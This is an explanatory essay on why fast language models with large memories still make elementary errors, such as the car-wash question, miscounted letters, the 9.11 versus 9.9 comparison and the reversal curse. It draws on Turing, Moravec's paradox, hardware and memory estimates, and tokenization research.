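# Why fast machines with vast memories make elementary errors, and how they differ from general intelligence

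## Machines that calculate fast and err on simple things

Computers have outdone people at arithmetic and storing information since the 1940s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now also write fluently, program and do advanced mathematics, but they still get some questions wrong that require no special knowledge. Two results from 2026 show how wide the gap between these abilities and failures can be.

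FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems written by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model's Tier 4 score as 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 right answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The score calls for some caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. But in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, an earlier OpenAI model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that the company could see and 55% of those it could not, so access gave that model no visible advantage.

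The other result concerns a question that circulated online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. In a single run, 42 of them answered "walk", and over ten runs only five answered "drive" every time.

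Astra came out half a year after Wunderlich's test, so the two results do not show one model doing both things, though they come close. AI systems from Google and OpenAI had already solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, The Indian Express reports, and months later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still chose "walk" ten times out of ten.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, including encyclopedia articles, news stories and computer programs. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that actually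 comes next probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which in natural logarithms is about 0.1 for *p* = 0.9 and 4.6 for *p* = 0.01. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower this penalty. Any grammar, geography or arithmetic that the weights come to encode is there because it improved the predictions. This stage of training favors true continuations only to the extent that they are also likely ones.

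To produce an answer, the software runs the network on the text so far, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so one run of a test like Wunderlich's can mislead. GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of ten runs and "walk" in the other three.

A model trained to predict text needs further training to become a useful assistant. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, writes that by the start of 2025 the large laboratories' further stages included supervised finetuning, which is training on sample answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the procedure adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. With human feedback, the scores derive from people's judgements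 of which answer is better. During 2025 the laboratories added a stage in which software scores the attempts, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

That last stage changed how models work through a problem. In a passage excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes models that learned, without being shown how, to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back over their steps. The intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer are called its chain of thought. According to *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first model trained this way, and it gave developers a new way to improve a model's ability by letting it write for longer. "Scale" therefore now includes the computing power used to run a model, as well as the computing power, data and model size used in training.

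A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so in use it can take in new information only through its context window, the text and images it can consider at once. OpenAI tests Astra on texts of up to a million tokens, far more than anyone can hold in mind, but a long enough job will fill a window of any size. Developers handle this in the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and runs its tools. OpenAI's programming harness, Codex, lets Astra carry notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. Keeping notes differs from continual learning, which means learning from experience after training without losing earlier knowledge.

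### Elementary errors and general intelligence

An elementary error is a mistake on a task that most adults without special training get right nearly every time. Applying this definition requires testing people. For the car-wash question, Wunderlich used Rapidata, a company that collects people's answers online, to put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. He found that 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than he had expected. Taken at face value, that result puts the question just outside the definition. Perhaps the question is harder than it looks, or perhaps people click carelessly when they have no real car to wash; the survey does not distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show whether one person, asked ten times, would waver as GPT-5 did. Still, 33 of the 53 models never gave the right answer, and a survey in which most people did give it does not make that failure look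 human.

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including new ones, as people do. In people, breadth and the ability to handle new tasks each come with something that observers cannot assume in machines.

Someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others, and a person's knowledge and problem-solving ability grow more or less together from birth to adulthood. Everyone therefore assumes, daily and without noticing, that a person who can do something hard can also do easier things of the same kind. Nobody tests whether a professor of number theory can tell which of two decimals is larger. This assumption is unreliable for language models, which is largely why their elementary errors are surprising.

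Unfamiliar situations show how far an ability carries over. A person who has learned to drive one car can drive most cars, and can work out what to do at a type of junction their instructor never mentioned. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of this ability, told The Indian Express in the spring of 2026 that AI "does not have general intelligence" and that what it has "is a lot of different skills." His remark is now slightly dated, because GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% under standard conditions on Chollet's own test of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But whatever a system scores, having many skills is different from being able to acquire new ones, and most benchmarks measure the skills it already has.

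Another measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the working time a skilled human would need. Like the other measures, time horizon matters most for frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time.

### Turing's two kinds of mistake

A computer can work exactly as designed and still make mistakes. Turing (1950) argued this in the early years of computing, when he proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. Critics objected that a few sums would unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing thought the objection confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false output, which is possible only when the output has a meaning. A machine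 that types "0 = 1" makes an error of conclusion even if it has no fault.

Turing also gave a less perverse example, a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from the cases it has met. He wrote that such a method must be expected to go wrong sometimes. This example has turned out to be important because language models are machines of this sort. When a language model answers "walk", the chips have very probably carried out every multiplication as designed. The elementary errors of language models are errors of conclusion, so more reliable hardware would not prevent them.

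Turing also thought machines were already fast enough. He estimated that the components of his day worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The obstacle, in his view, was writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of code a day, and he thought sixty people working at that rate might finish it in fifty years. As a shortcut, he suggested writing a program for the mind of a child and then educating it.

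### Moravec's paradox

For several decades, most researchers wrote the rules for their programs themselves. This worked well for chess, logic and algebra, but badly for nearly everything a small child can do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

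Moravec's *The Universal Robot* describes how groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec also compares people and computers at arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, published in 1873 and wrong after the 527th, while a computer in 1989 produced more than a billion. Moravec judged the ordinary computers of his time to be a million times better than people at arithmetic, about level with them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. These ratios are rough, since he estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the circuitry of the retina,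 but nobody doubted that computers compared best with people at arithmetic and worst at perception, movement and common sense.

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1986 that we are least aware of what our minds do best. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, remarked that early researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated scientists found challenging, so they included chess and symbolic integration but not telling a coffee cup from a chair.

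Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on sight and movement to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and it looks difficult to us because we do it poorly.

The evolutionary explanation has gaps. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds the condition that an old skill must also have mattered a great deal for reproduction. He also notes that the genome holds far too little information to specify the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution can have shaped only the design of the learner, and each brain has to learn the rest within a lifetime. His most useful suggestion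 is that the pattern seems paradoxical because we call a task easy when nearly everybody does it equally well, and people differ little where selection has been strong. If he is right, the errors we call elementary include those on the tasks for which evolution has best prepared human brains.

Arvind Narayanan goes further and doubts that there is a pattern to explain (Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, and if they leave both out, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty whether or not one exists across all tasks. Computer vision was also a standard example of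 the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks suddenly became good at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. And reasoning was only ever easy for machines in closed domains with fixed rules, like chess. In open domains it depends on common sense, which is supposed to be hard for them.

These are good objections to the paradox as a law about which tasks will be hard for machines, but they are weaker against it as a description of what programmers could write down. People can state the rules of checkers but not the rules by which they recognise a cup. This is roughly Minsky's point, and it doesn't depend on evolutionary history. On this reading, the paradox applies to machines programmed with explicit rules, and should weaken when machines are built differently.

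### Jagged intelligence

The way these machines were built did change, and their abilities became uneven in a different way. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues posted a paper on a field experiment with consultants, who worked at Boston Consulting Group, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about equally hard. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy posted a note on "jagged intelligence", a term he said he had come up with. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Mollick replied within minutes, pointing to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

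Jagged intelligence is a mix of very strong and very weak abilities where a person's would be more even. Karpathy, in *Jagged Intelligence*, gave examples from the best models of mid-2024. They could solve complex mathematics problems and identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers, but they also judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, counted only two letters "r" in "barrier", could not tell whether two circles overlap, and made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe. He did not think these gaps were fundamental. He thought models mainly lacked "cognitive self-knowledge", a grasp of what they can and cannot do, and expected the remedy to take better training methods as well as more scale.

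Tic-tac-toe is on that list, but Narayanan names it among the tasks that are easy for people and machines alike. The list and Narayanan are both right because they refer to different kinds of machine. A conventional program consists of rules that a programmer wrote. A student can write one that never loses at tic-tac-toe, but it will do nothing else. Turing likewise described the machines of his day as useless when asked for something "minutely different". Moravec's example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it contains no model of people, diseases or bicycles. A language model can discuss all three, along with most other subjects that people write about. It gained this ability in a way more like the education of Turing's child machine. Nobody wrote the rules it follows, so there is no known rule that guarantees its next move in tic-tac-toe.

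Learned models handle a broader range of tasks than conventional programs, but less exactly. Moravec's contrast between arithmetic and common sense was about conventional programs, while the contrast between Tier 4 and the car wash is about learned models, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

Learned models and conventional software now work together. When Epoch AI tests a model on FrontierMath, it lets the model write and run Python programs, so the model can propose an approach and leave long calculations to software that does them reliably. This helps only when the model treats the problem as one for calculation. Even then, a program could correctly compare the times for walking and driving 50 metres without accounting for the need to bring the car.

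## What a machine's speed and memory consist of

The usual measure of a computer's speed is floating-point operations per second. One such operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers in a form like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent. Running a language model consists almost entirely of these operations. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are processors designed for AI, performs 50 quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁶) of them per second when it runs a trained model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 22 terabytes per second.

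The figure of 50 quadrillion operations per second applies only to 4-bit numbers, which can take at most sixteen values, so the chip rounds heavily. Language models work well despite this rounding, but most scientific computing needs 64-bit numbers. Wccftech lists 33 trillion operations per second for 64-bit numbers, about 1,500 times fewer.

### From operations to tokens and copies

These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast a model can produce tokens. At 4 bits each, the weights of a hypothetical trillion-weight model fill 500 gigabytes, so the model needs two Rubin chips. To produce one token, the chips fetch every weight from memory and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. Fetching 500 gigabytes at the chips' combined 44 terabytes per second takes about 11 milliseconds, so a single conversation can get at most 88 tokens per second.

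The pair does the two trillion operations in only 20 microseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle for the rest of the 11 milliseconds while data arrives from memory. To reduce this idle time, operators use each fetched weight for many conversations at once, up to about 570 in this example. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can perform 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At two trillion operations per token, that is a billion tokens per second, enough for more than ten million simultaneous conversations.

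All of these figures are upper limits, because they leave out the work of consulting earlier text and moving data between chips, which can be considerable. But many current models use only some of their weights for each token, so they run faster than the example. Because the copies all have the same weights, ten million of them asked about the car wash are likely to make the same mistake, unlike ten million people, who would make different mistakes for different reasons.

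### How fast people are

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 88 tokens per second is 66 words per second, while a good typist types two. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, express such human speeds in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so two words per second, at five characters per word, is 10 bits per second.

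The typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube before putting on the blindfold and solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5, or about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Their estimates for a dozen activities range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and they take about 10 as typical.

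By the measure used for the typist, the example model's 66 words per second in one conversation carry 330 bits per second, about 33 times the human rate. This lead is smaller than the hardware figures might suggest. The machine's enormous totals come from running many conversations in parallel.

The human figure depends on how much predictability the researcher allows for. Zheng and Meister list 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech, the latter from another group's study of 17 languages. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider such estimates good to about a factor of ten. The figure also covers only behaviour in which an observer can tell a right response from a wrong one. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding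 "airtight" for conscious tasks but added that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. This is a serious omission for a comparison with machines, because Moravec found computers weakest at abilities like walking.

The figure of ten bits per second also measures a person's output, which is a poor guide to how much work the brain does. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can pass on 1.6 billion bits per second, so the nervous system discards nearly everything it receives. The best-known estimate of the brain's work comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His preferred method estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. He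 found answers from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He put less weight on Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.

One Rubin chip performs 50 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. But his plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He thinks it less than 10% likely that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ operations per second, a rate that the data centre above exceeds. The comparison also counts only operations, and a machine that performs enough of them can still have too little memory or move data too slowly.

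Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that the computer has the right software. He counts trained weights as software, and says that creating it may be very hard. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020. That was already above his plausible range, but nobody had software that would make Fugaku as capable as a person.

### What the weights can hold

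A language model keeps information in its weights, its context window, and whatever files or search engines its harness connects it to. Only the weights carry over into every conversation.

It is hard to measure what weights hold, because a model can produce a sentence without having stored it. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised the digits or may have worked them out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got round this by training models on random tokens, where there is nothing to work out. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. They then computed how many bits it would take to write the sequence down with the trained model's help, which is −log₂ *p* if the model gives the sequence probability *p*. The difference is what the model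 has stored:

stored bits = 704 − (−log₂ *p*)

A model that gives every token in a sequence a probability of 1/2,048 has stored none of the sequence's 704 bits, while one that predicts each token with near certainty has stored almost all of them.

As the researchers enlarged the training set, the total amount of retrievable data in the weights rose, then leveled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight. Each weight took up 16 bits, so most of that space did not hold retrievable data. Using 32 bits per weight instead raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

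Other measurements give different numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and uses a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own family of models and got about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, and found at least 2 bits per adapter weight on one model. Training does not always store information as efficiently as possible, so these results are better read as what a given procedure achieved than as a physical constant.

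At 3.6 bits each, a trillion weights would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The largest model in the random-token experiments had about 20 million weights, so this extrapolates by a factor of 50,000. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At around four characters per token, that is 60 trillion characters, or about 60 terabytes of plain text. Because English is so predictable, it is fairer to compare the weights' capacity with the size of the text after ideal compression. At one bit per character, that is 7.5 terabytes, still about 17 times what the trillion weights could hold.

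So even a model that used all its weights to store the text could keep only about 6% of it word for word. A model also needs its weights for grammar, programming and everything else it can do. The model that was actually trained on those 15 trillion tokens had 8 billion weights, with room for less than a two-thousandth of the text. Most passages can't be stored intact, though one that recurs thousands of times, such as a famous speech, still can be.

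Morris and colleagues then turned from random tokens to real text, with duplicates removed. The models memorised the training set when it was small enough to fit. Once it exceeded their capacity, they began to get better at predicting text they had never seen, perhaps because a network with no room for separate records has to store what many passages have in common. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on small sets could do this for every training passage. Models trained on large sets completed passages from the training set hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from good prediction rather than recall.

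The weights hold far more than a person learns. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who took in information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. But the model uses the same process to recall a fact as to compose something plausible, and the output looks the same either way. Errors are most likely with rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and a hundred passes through the data.

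### Facts stored in one direction

Weights also differ from a database in how a user can retrieve a fact. If a database row pairs a person with their mother, a user can find either one from the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) showed that language models often lack this symmetry. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it usually failed when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

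The results for celebrities are inconclusive, because web pages mention the mother mostly in connection with the son. So the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had composed a certain piece of music. Models trained on sentences that put the name before the description could give the description when prompted with the name, but they did no better than chance at giving the name when prompted with the description.

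The cause is probably the training penalty. Training on a sentence that names Tom Cruise before his mother adjusts the weights to make her name more likely after his, but this adjustment doesn't make his name more likely after hers. If the training text never puts her name first, the model has little chance to learn that order.

People have a milder form of the same problem. Anyone can recite the alphabet, but few can recite it backwards quickly. Forgetting the name of an actor's mother is not an elementary error, but it would be strange for a person to know that she is his mother and not see that he is her son. Models can also make that inference when the sentence stating the relationship is in the context window, so the failure is in recall from the weights rather than in reasoning.

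In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues proposed training on each text a second time in reversed order while keeping names intact. This helps, but the model still has to learn the second direction separately. The original experiments used models that are now several generations old. A newer model can also work around the problem by listing likely sons in its chain of thought and checking each one in the direction it knows, or by searching the web.

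### Details missed in long texts

The context window holds text exactly as it arrived. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 52 hours to read at 238 words per minute, the rate Xie and Alanwar give for non-fiction. The two chips in the earlier example could run those tokens through the weights in 20 seconds, though relating the tokens to one another would add time, perhaps a lot.

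Having a sentence in the window does not guarantee that it affects the answer. As the network processes each token, it scores the earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes in information from each token according to its share. This mechanism is called attention. Suppose one token among *n* has a score of *s* and all the others score 0. Its share is then

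e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n* − 1)

With *s* = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention in a text of a thousand tokens and 2% in a text of a million. Real networks run many such mechanisms in parallel and can learn larger gaps between scores, so they do not necessarily fail on long texts. But additional tokens draw attention away from the relevant one, especially when many of them look relevant too.

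The standard test hides a sentence in a long text and asks about it, often in much the same words, so a model can pass by matching the wording. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this overlap. For example, it might hide a sentence about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, then ask which character has been to Dresden. Nearly all the models tested, including GPT-4o, did well on short texts but much worse on long ones, and their performance began to decline at lengths well below those that developers advertised.

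Answering that question requires knowing where the opera house is. *Context Rot* (2025), by Hong and colleagues at the database company Chroma, used simpler tasks. In one, a model had to copy out a text that repeated a single word, with one different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, though the instruction stayed the same. A person might also lose count, but probably wouldn't find the instruction harder to understand by the tenth page. Both tests show that a model's window can accept more text than the model can use well, but neither covers the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how large the drop is today.

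### Files and search

External files are by far the best of a model's stores for exact recall. They aren't limited by the capacity of the model's weights or the length of its context window. A disk returns every character unchanged, and a search engine will find a page that names Tom Cruise and a relative when given either name.

The weakness of search is that someone or something has to decide to use it. A model whose weights supply a fluent wrong answer may never search. If it does, a poorly chosen query can return a page about a different person with the same name. The results then go into the context window, where a long document causes the difficulties just described. A person with a good library has similar problems, but people often notice when they don't know something, which prompts them to look it up.

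### Exact chips and inexact sums

A language model is less reliable at arithmetic than the computer it runs on, because the chip uses its multiplications to run the model rather than to work out the multiplication in the question.

Suppose a user asks the trillion-weight model to multiply two seven-digit numbers without any tools. For every token of the answer, the chips carry out about two trillion operations on the weights and on lists of numbers that represent the text so far. None of those operations multiplies the user's two numbers, although a single multiplication instruction on the same hardware would give the exact product. Instead, the model produces the digits that training has made likely after such a question, using whatever method the network has learned.

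More precise hardware would not help much. A chip that carried every weight to sixty-four binary places would only run the same learned method more precisely, and would usually produce the same wrong digits. The user benefits from the hardware's exact arithmetic only when the model uses ordinary software, such as a line of Python, to do the sum.

### Faster wrong answers and better ones

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a faster computer only makes a bad algorithm give its wrong answer sooner. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had made a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A mind could surpass ours in speed, by doing what a human mind does but much faster, or in quality, by being at least as fast and much smarter. He also described a collective form, in which many lesser minds together outperform any single one. The car-wash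 models seem to illustrate both writers' points, since they are fast and run in many copies but still give the wrong answer, "walk".

But developers have found that letting a model compute for longer before it answers raises its accuracy on many tasks, which one would not expect from either remark. Part of the explanation is that quick answers take little computation. Reading the car-wash question and replying with one word might take 60 tokens, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations for the trillion-weight model. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a brain performs that many in about an eighth of a second. The comparison is very rough, but it suggests that a model answering at once has done less computation than a person who pauses to think, however fast its chips are.

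Whether more computation helps depends on how it is used. The simplest method is to run the same model several times and take the majority answer. GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs. If its true rate is 70% and the runs are independent, a majority of eleven runs will be right 92% of the time, so Russell's remark is too strong for a model that is usually right. But if a model is right only 30% of the time, the same vote is right 8% of the time, so the extra computation lowers its accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" in all ten runs, and voting is unlikely to correct that.

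A second use of speed is to generate many attempts and check them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a reliable test can recognise a right answer, 500 independent attempts will include one with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Bostrom's distinction becomes less clear here, since a fast but mediocre problem-solver with a good test can produce the results of an excellent one. Mathematics and programming often supply such tests, in the form of proof checkers and trial runs of the code, but everyday questions seldom do. For example, software can check that a plan for washing a car includes bringing the car only if somebody has already thought of that requirement.

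Writing a longer chain of thought differs from both because it changes the calculation instead of repeating it. Each intermediate result goes into the context window, and later tokens can build on it. Once a model has written "the car must be at the car wash", it is much more likely to continue with "drive". Reinforcement learning made models better at producing such steps, which was a change of software in Carlsmith's sense. Russell's point therefore holds up fairly well against the recent gains. The additional computation helped so much because training had given the models a better way to use it.

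## Letters and numbers inside a language model

### How a tokenizer cuts words

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text. After many thousands of merges, a common word is usually one token and a rarer word is several. Because the cuts depend on frequency, they may not fall between syllables or anywhere else that makes sense to a reader. The cuts also differ between models, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with the word "strawberry". *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry" as a typical split of that word.

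The model receives three numbers in place of these pieces, each giving a token's position in a fixed vocabulary. The weights contain an embedding, a long list of numbers, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the first layer of the network works only with embeddings. The number for "berry" does not indicate that the word has five letters, two of them "r", just as a phone number does not indicate how to spell its owner's name. Developers accept this because every token requires computation, and a model that read single letters would have several times as many tokens to process.

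Models learn a good deal of spelling anyway. Training text includes dictionaries, typing errors, rhymes and words spelled out with hyphens, where the letters of "berry" help to predict the next token. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured this learning in 16 open models (whose weights anyone can download) with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They put a word into a sentence that contained no question about it, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the word's last letter from the numbers inside the network. In all 16 models, the probe was more accurate on words left out of its training than the best guess from a word's length and an unordered set of its letters. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the embeddings.

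When the prompt asked for the letter, more information about it appeared in the later layers, at the point where the model was about to answer. Larger models showed more of this late information, but the amount of spelling information stored with the word itself did not reliably increase with model size. Acharya and colleagues do not establish what produces the late information. Their results do rule out the simplest explanation of miscounting, that a model has no access to letters at all.

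### Miscounted letters

In early 2025, *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the letter "r" in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate. Leading models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly. In November 2025, though, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by slightly varying the question, for example by adding an "r" or using a made-up word. The examples are selected screenshots, so they show that such errors still happened but not how often. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question.

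The systematic tests of 2026 cover smaller open models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several of these models counted letters correctly only about 33% of the time, no better than random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight newer models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, could count the total number of letters in a word. Without written steps, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that form a single token and for 46.2% of those that take six or more. With written steps, the figures were 100% and 75%. In one error, Gemma4-31B counted eleven letters in "undeclared" instead of ten.

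A word of six tokens is also longer than a word of one, so length alone could explain the drop. The researchers therefore repeated their tests on random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, about 1.9 characters each against 3.2 for English, so more of the letters are visible to the model. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no clear difference in accuracy, but in 23 of the 25 that did, the random strings were easier. This is good evidence that tokens matter.

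*Byte Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read text in bytes (one byte holds one English letter), supports the same conclusion. One group of models scored above 99% at swapping letters within a word, and the other scored between 3% and 18%. The weaker group spelled random strings almost perfectly but spelled only 52% to 82% of real words correctly, as expected of a model that reads tokens.

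Tokenization only partly explains why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025) found that counting errors depended mostly on how often the letter occurred in the word, and only weakly on how the tokenizer had split it. Token length mattered most when models had to locate a letter. So a model may have access to a word's letters and still count them poorly.

When a model spells out a word, each letter enters the context window separately, so only the counting should remain. This usually helps, but *State Stream Transformer (SST)* records a model that wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and then counted two "r"s instead of three. Another model, in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), found all four "r"s in the misspelling "strawberrry", then wrote repeated doubts about its count and stated that the normal spelling has two. Written steps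 can also lower accuracy. Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B four solved examples and asked whether words were palindromes. It scored 95.2% when it answered directly and 88.6% when it wrote out its thinking first. With no examples, writing out its thinking raised the score from 91.9% to 95.5%.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or any other flagship model from autumn 2026. It would be wrong to say that the best models still miscount "strawberry", but it is too early to say that they can count the letters in any word.

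### Why 9.11 can come out larger than 9.9

Karpathy's 2024 list also included an error in an even simpler task, comparing two decimals. Models said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers will judge 9.11 to be larger because 11 is more than 9.

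This can't be the full explanation, because the same tokens can lead to different answers. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong in a question-and-answer layout and always right in a plainer layout ending in "Answer:". It also compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both layouts, even though 12 is bigger than 7, just as 11 is bigger than 8.

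Another explanation is that people use digits in more than one way. As a quantity, 9.11 is smaller than 9.9, but in software versions and manual sections, 9.11 comes after 9.9. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The judgements fitted a mixture of two measures: how many digits one would have to change to turn one number into the other, and how far apart the numbers are on a logarithmic scale. The models treated numbers partly as strings of characters and partly as quantities. Context changed how much each measure counted, but the models still mixed the two.

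On this account, the surrounding words make one reading more likely than the other. This fits Sandoval's results better than the tokenizer explanation does, but it doesn't explain why a question-and-answer layout should suggest version numbers. Sandoval traced the difference to the attention mechanisms in the tenth of the model's 32 layers. When he copied their pattern from a run that gave the right answer into one that gave the wrong answer, the model answered correctly, and the reverse swap made it answer wrongly. He also claims that only the even-numbered mechanisms in that layer can compare numbers, but this surprising claim rests on one small model and mostly one pair of decimals. He reports a thousand runs per layout, but with randomness switched off, those runs are nearly identical.

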